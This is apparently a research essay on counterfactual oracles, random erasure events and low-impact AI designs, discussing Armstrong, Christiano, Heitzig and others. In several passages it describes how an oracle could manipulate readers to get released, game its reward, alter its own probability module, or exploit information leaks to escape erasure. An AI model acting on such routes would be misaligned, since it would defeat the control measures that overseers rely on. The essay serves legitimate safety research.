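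## Anchoring a query to a designated random event

QACI asks how a person would have replied to a different file, so it has to define a change to the file that changes nothing else. Designers can avoid this problem by building the alternative into the world beforehand. Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* proposes choosing a random event X that the agent can't influence, such as a well-defined chaotic process or the recorded but still unrevealed result of a past process. The designers then make the event they want to ask about depend on X. For example, people might read an AI's message if X = 1, while a machine erases it first if X = 0. "What would have happened if nobody had read the message?" then means "What happens if X = 0?" The designers can make X = 0 very unlikely, provided it remains possible.

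Anchoring the query to a designated random event turns the counterfactual into an ordinary conditional probability. Because a fair draw has no causes that also affect the outcome, conditioning on X = 0 gives the same answer as do(X = 0), and the agent doesn't have to find an equation to remove.

The designers could connect the tea assistant's power switch to a device that keeps the assistant off on a random 1% of afternoons. On those afternoons the human makes their own drink, and a kitchen log records which one. The query becomes "How probable is it that the human makes tea, given that the device keeps the assistant off?" The new query doesn't mention P, so P can split or disappear without affecting it. The assistant can't change the answer by pressuring the human on other afternoons, because the pressure comes after the draw. But yesterday's pressure may influence what the human makes today,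 so a daily draw protects the query only against what the assistant does that day.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the method to oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still influence the world through its answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the company goes bankrupt as a result, and the system gets full reward for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worse case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and the oracle would then get the highest possible reward.

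Let F be the number to predict, such as a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. An erasure event E occurs with a small probability.

- If E occurs, nobody reads o. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and gives the oracle a reward of S(F, o).
- If E doesn't occur, the designers give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read o.

S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If m is the expected value of F given E, then

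expected score given E = −(variance of F given E) − (m − o)²

Since nobody reads o when E occurs, the oracle's answer can't affect m or the variance. It affects only the last term, so the best answer is o = m. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns no reward, because people read it only when the reward is already zero.

Other scoring rules work too. Any smooth, strictly convex curve g gives the rule S = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The expected score is the height, at m, of the tangent to the curve at o. The tangent lies below the curve except at o, so the oracle again does best by answering m.

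Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people see it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if people see a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased answers.

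The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not in the others, where it kept predicting 6 for a company that would make 7.8. If all the companies are equally common, even a perfect predictor of the profits they make when its answers go unread has a mean squared error of about 19 when people read those answers. The experiment confirms that the network learns to predict the unread case. It doesn't test whether the design would restrain a manipulative oracle, because this network could not plan or persuade anyone.

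The design also limits what people can ask, because the automatic system has to be able to score an answer that nobody has read. An oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work has a reason to answer well only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Learning is also slow, since if the device erases 1% of answers, an oracle that needs 5,000 scored answers has to answer about 500,000 questions. A participant in the discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* worries that the many rewards of zero could mislead a learning system, and others suggest skipping the update in those cases or training the oracle on other data first.

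### Readers and rival oracles

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the unread answer describes the wrong world because it assumes that nobody reads it. Whoever asked the question knew that this assumption would be false once someone read the answer. For the company that would have made 6, the only prediction that comes true after people read it is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

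There may be several predictions that would stay true if announced. In Heitzig's example, a start-up has a 0.1 chance of success if the oracle announces 0.1, and a 0.9 chance if it announces 0.9, so the oracle would determine the start-up's chance by choosing which to announce. Heitzig proposes instead reporting the smallest set that contains exactly the values that could come true if people adopted some part of the set as their forecast. For simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild assumption, this is the interval from the value that would hold if nobody read the forecast to a self-fulfilling value. The same rule would give 6 to 10.5 for the company.

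Heitzig's objection is strong for someone who wants a forecast to act on, but it matters less for the tea query. The assistant's designers want to know what the human would choose without the assistant's influence, so the unread world is the right one to use.

People who lose an answer may also look for a replacement. If the first oracle expects them to ask a second oracle the same question, its best answer is based on people reading the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that people mustn't ask again after an erasure. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect operators to want an answer to every question and keep asking, perhaps in different words. They also imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer stays hidden but expects people to read the other's.

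Suppose the fictional companies' unread profit is 6 and people follow whichever answer they can still read. The first oracle's best answer is then 0.7 × 6 plus 0.6 times the second oracle's answer, and the second oracle's best answer depends on the first's in the same way. Both oracles give their best answer only if both answer 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling prediction that the erasures should have prevented. If a single random event hid both answers, each oracle would go back to answering 6, but the rival companies would have to agree to share that event.

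### Acting as if something improbable had happened

An oracle's designers can choose when to reward it. For an agent that cares about the state of the world, they can get a similar effect by changing its utility function. Armstrong's version of this uses what he calls a false thermodynamic miracle. A signal travels along a wire through a noisy gas, and X is the tiny chance that the gas molecules happen to overwrite it with a random signal. The designers give the agent a constant utility C in every world without X, and its ordinary utility u in worlds with X. For an action a,

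expected utility = P(not X) × C + P(X) × (expected u given X and a)

The action affects only the last factor, so the agent does whatever would be best if X were certain, however small P(X) is. Its beliefs remain accurate, and it fully expects the signal to get through. If the signal arrives unchanged, the agent acts as if the gas had overwritten it with an identical signal, because that is the only remaining case in which its actions matter.

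*Utility vs Probability* treats this as an extreme case of a general rule. Doubling the differences in utility between actions in worlds with X has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the odds of X. Making utility constant in all other worlds has the same effect as ruling those worlds out. A commenter asked how this could be safer than giving the agent a false belief, since the agent would behave identically. The author replied that changing one probability means adjusting many related ones, whereas a new utility function is consistent automatically. But the usual way to make X more likely, scaling up the probability of every world that contains it, also keeps the beliefs consistent. The method therefore doesn't avoid any harmful behaviour that the equivalent false belief would cause.

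It also requires that the agent can't affect the probability of X. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 in worlds with X. If C is 0, the agent has a reason to cause X, and if C is 20, it has a reason to prevent X. Setting C to 10 makes the agent indifferent, but the designers would have to get that figure from the agent's own expectations, which may change. For example, if X depends on a coin toss and someone the agent dislikes then bets on the coin, the agent may care how it lands.

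### Measuring an AI's impact against a blocked signal

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a noisy wire to define how much an AI changes the world. The signal that turns on the AI has a tiny chance of failing to get through. Let X now mean that the signal gets through, and ¬X that the gas blocks it. The AI's utility is

U = u − μR

where u rewards it for its task, R measures how much the world given X differs from the world given ¬X, and μ sets the weight of that difference. The designers put an upper limit on u so that success at the task can't outweigh an enormous impact.

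Any AI moves some particles, so the two worlds always differ in their finest details. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare them using millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a combination of values for all these variables, one possible measure is

R = the largest value of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)| over all V

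The variables don't have to mean what their names suggest, so the designers can define the stock exchange figure as the output of a particular wire. In a world with no stock exchange, the wire might carry only noise, but the AI can still compare the noise given X with the noise given ¬X. This makes the design less vulnerable to ontology shifts than the tea query, which depends entirely on P. Even if one variable among billions splits or loses its counterpart, the rest still constrain the AI.

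This particular formula can understate the AI's control, however. Suppose there are 20 independent yes/no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no. Every combination then has a probability of about one in a million. An AI that took complete control of one variable would change each of these probabilities by only about one in a million, so R would be tiny. Adding up the changes for all the combinations would give 1, which reflects the AI's control much better.

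A low-impact AI may also be unable to do anything useful. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can each supply one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each has its own noisy wire. Alice counts its impact only in worlds where Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so Alice can give the correct first coordinate and still have a low impact. The same is true of Bob. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. But if they were robots that could see each other, each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work, and their behaviour would become unpredictable.

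The AI calculates R with its own probability module, which makes redefinition possible even if the AI can't influence X. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against defining the module as "the output of that box over there", since the AI could alter the box. They consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its successors had low impact too, but don't find it fully reassuring. *Low impact agency* (2023), a later review, concludes that many problems remain in both defining and implementing low impact.

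### Very unlikely events

In the discussion below Armstrong's 2015 proposal, Christiano warns against conditioning on extremely unlikely events, partly because this can lead to strange beliefs. Suppose the tea assistant thinks there is a one in a billion chance that someone has rigged its device to give X = 0 half the time. If an honest device gives X = 0 once in a million draws, the probability of rigging given X = 0 is about 1 in 2,000. If an honest device gives it only once in a trillion draws, that probability is 99.8%. The assistant would then answer the query by predicting what the human drinks when someone has rigged the device.

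Christiano also points out that the answer depends on how people behave in these rare cases. If a button that works 99.999999% of the time fails, its operators will probably panic and turn the machine off anyway, so an agent that plans for that case has to account for their reaction.

*Humans get different counterfactuals* proposes a remedy for the second problem. The signal first passes through a stage that blocks it 1% of the time, then through the stage with the very rare block. People can't tell which stage stopped the signal. If the rare block has a probability of one in a million, people who blame the first stage will be right about 9,999 times out of 10,000. They can also plan for a 1% failure in advance, for example by committing not to switch the AI on again immediately.

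The agent still conditions on the rare block, so this doesn't prevent strange beliefs. Designers who can tolerate a 1% failure rate could instead have the agent condition on the common block, which would help with both problems. Christiano accepts that conditioning on reasonably likely events is natural. The tea assistant's designers can easily tolerate this rate, since they lose one afternoon in a hundred, but a system that people rely on constantly might need a rarer event.

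Soares raised a different objection, which applies if an agent uses the method to evaluate its own choices. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. An accurate predictor puts a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Suppose X = 1 means the prediction is correct, and X = 0 means it may not match the agent's choice. An agent that conditions on X = 0 treats the contents of the closed box as fixed, so it takes both boxes and almost always misses the million. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, also leads an agent to take both boxes.

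Armstrong replied that he meant the method for events other than the agent's own decisions, perhaps past events, that could have turned out differently. For example, designers could arrange for a stop button to take effect only if someone presses it and X = 1. The agent would then plan for X = 0, and the designers wouldn't need to define a world in which nobody presses the button. This answers Soares's objection for queries like the assistant's, where a device rather than the agent's decision determines which case occurs.

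### Whether the event stays random

*JFK was not assassinated* explains that supposing X = 0 may change the agent's beliefs about what happens after the draw, but should hardly change its beliefs about what happened before. The event doesn't have to be truly random, as long as the agent can't predict the result. As the agent's model of physics improves, however, it may learn to predict the event, for example by learning to predict the chaotic process that produces it. X = 0 then becomes evidence about the past.

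Suppose the tea assistant's device relies on electrical noise, and half of all afternoons are cold. The assistant learns that the device keeps it off on 1.6% of cold afternoons and 0.4% of warm ones, so 80% of the afternoons when the device keeps it off are cold. Left alone, the human makes tea on 80% of cold afternoons and 30% of warm ones, or 55% overall, which is below the threshold of 0.6. But on the afternoons when the device keeps the assistant off, the human makes tea 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of the time. Conditioning on X = 0 no longer gives the same answer as do(X=0), and the assistant serves tea when it shouldn't. It can correct the error if it knows today's temperature, but other influences on both the device and the human may be harder to measure.

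In the extreme case, the assistant can calculate every draw from earlier events. If it knows that today's result is X = 1, then X = 0 is possible only if the past was different. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) illustrates the ambiguity with two people on a roof that has no safety net. The first says that the second would die if they jumped. The second, who does not want to die, replies that there would be a net if they jumped. Neither seems wrong, because they hold different facts fixed. The designers want the first kind of answer, which keeps the past as it was, but an agent that conditions on X = 0 will give the second. To give the first, it would have to intervene on X, which requires an equation for X in whatever model it has by then.

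A quantum measurement, as in QACI, is a safer choice because standard quantum theory gives no way to predict the result from earlier facts. Even if a later theory included hidden causes, the method would still work unless the agent could observe those causes or they also influenced the human.

### Erasing the answer in the world or only in the model

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes two versions of an oracle that predicts its next observation. In the first, a device actually erases some of the answers, and the oracle receives a special message, e, when this happens. It always gives the prediction that would be best if it had just received e. In the second, there is no message, and the oracle conditions on an erasure within its causal model of the world.

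The version with real erasures depends less on the oracle's ontology. Like a stored file, e is a fixed symbol that the oracle can recognise exactly. If the designers also score the oracle only after real erasures, its reward doesn't depend on its own concept of an erasure, so it gains no reward by counting other cases as erasures. After its model changes, it can keep learning from new erased answers.

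In the other version, "erasure" is a variable in the oracle's model, as P is in the assistant's. A better model might distinguish between people not seeing the answer, not understanding it and not acting on it, and the oracle would then have to decide which of these the designers meant. The causal diagram in Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper takes the reward from a counterfactual copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer, but it similarly doesn't define what counts as reading. Holtman's planning world also relies on the model to represent the imagined situation correctly.

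Rubi and Johannes distinguish between an oracle that understands the real world but aims to predict a different one, and an oracle whose world model doesn't include the fact that people will read its answers. They think the second would be safer but much harder to build, because the oracle might infer its own existence from a fact as simple as machines being able to make predictions. They also note that nobody can check predictions about a purely imaginary world, so training might favour imaginary worlds that are easy to predict.

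The oracle's predictions also depend on which imaginary world it considers. If it assumes that it doesn't exist, it may predict that people will build another oracle. If it assumes that no oracles can exist, its predictions are about a very different world, and someone has to decide whether trading software or a human forecaster counts as an oracle. If it assumes only that a single answer is hidden, nobody has to define what an oracle is.

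A real erasure works only if nothing leaks. Armstrong states this as a condition on the next observation, o. For any history h and any two predictions p and p′,

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′)

This is a fact about the world, so it doesn't depend on the oracle's concepts, but the designers may be wrong about it. A technician might find the erased answer in a log, or the answer might slightly change how much power the computer uses. An oracle that understands physics better than its designers could discover a leak they don't know about, and would then have an incentive to use it.

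A critic in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* argues that the design depends on outwitting a superintelligence, which might attack the system that scores its answers. Another participant replies that the scoring can be as simple as measuring the distance between two numbers. This makes the scoring system harder to manipulate than a person, but the designers must also protect the sensors that report the true value of F.

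Random erasure has a further advantage over training an oracle once on old data. Because the oracle can't predict which answers the device will hide, the hidden answers are a random sample of all its answers, including those it gives after circumstances have changed. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, Christiano argues that a system that behaves well on the sampled cases must also behave well on the others. This requires that the system can't tell which cases are sampled when it answers, so it would have to either learn of an erasure only afterwards or receive e every time.

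Even a perfect random event only determines what "if the assistant had stayed off" means. The designers still have to choose what to measure on those afternoons. The kitchen log records what the human drank, which may differ from what the human wanted. If the human takes whichever tin is at the front of the cupboard, the log depends partly on who last tidied the cupboard. An assistant that tidied it yesterday could therefore influence today's answer, even though it can't affect the draw.

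Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a design that needs no random event, so nobody would have to define an erasure or wait for one. They would train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never use the effects of its answers as a training signal. The predictor could forecast what its own answers will cause, but training would not reward it for causing one result rather than another. However, people would phrase their questions as statements in ordinary language, such as "the human wants tea". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of such a statement must come from the broader pattern of evidence and not only from its wording, so the tea assistant's designers would again depend on a learned concept.
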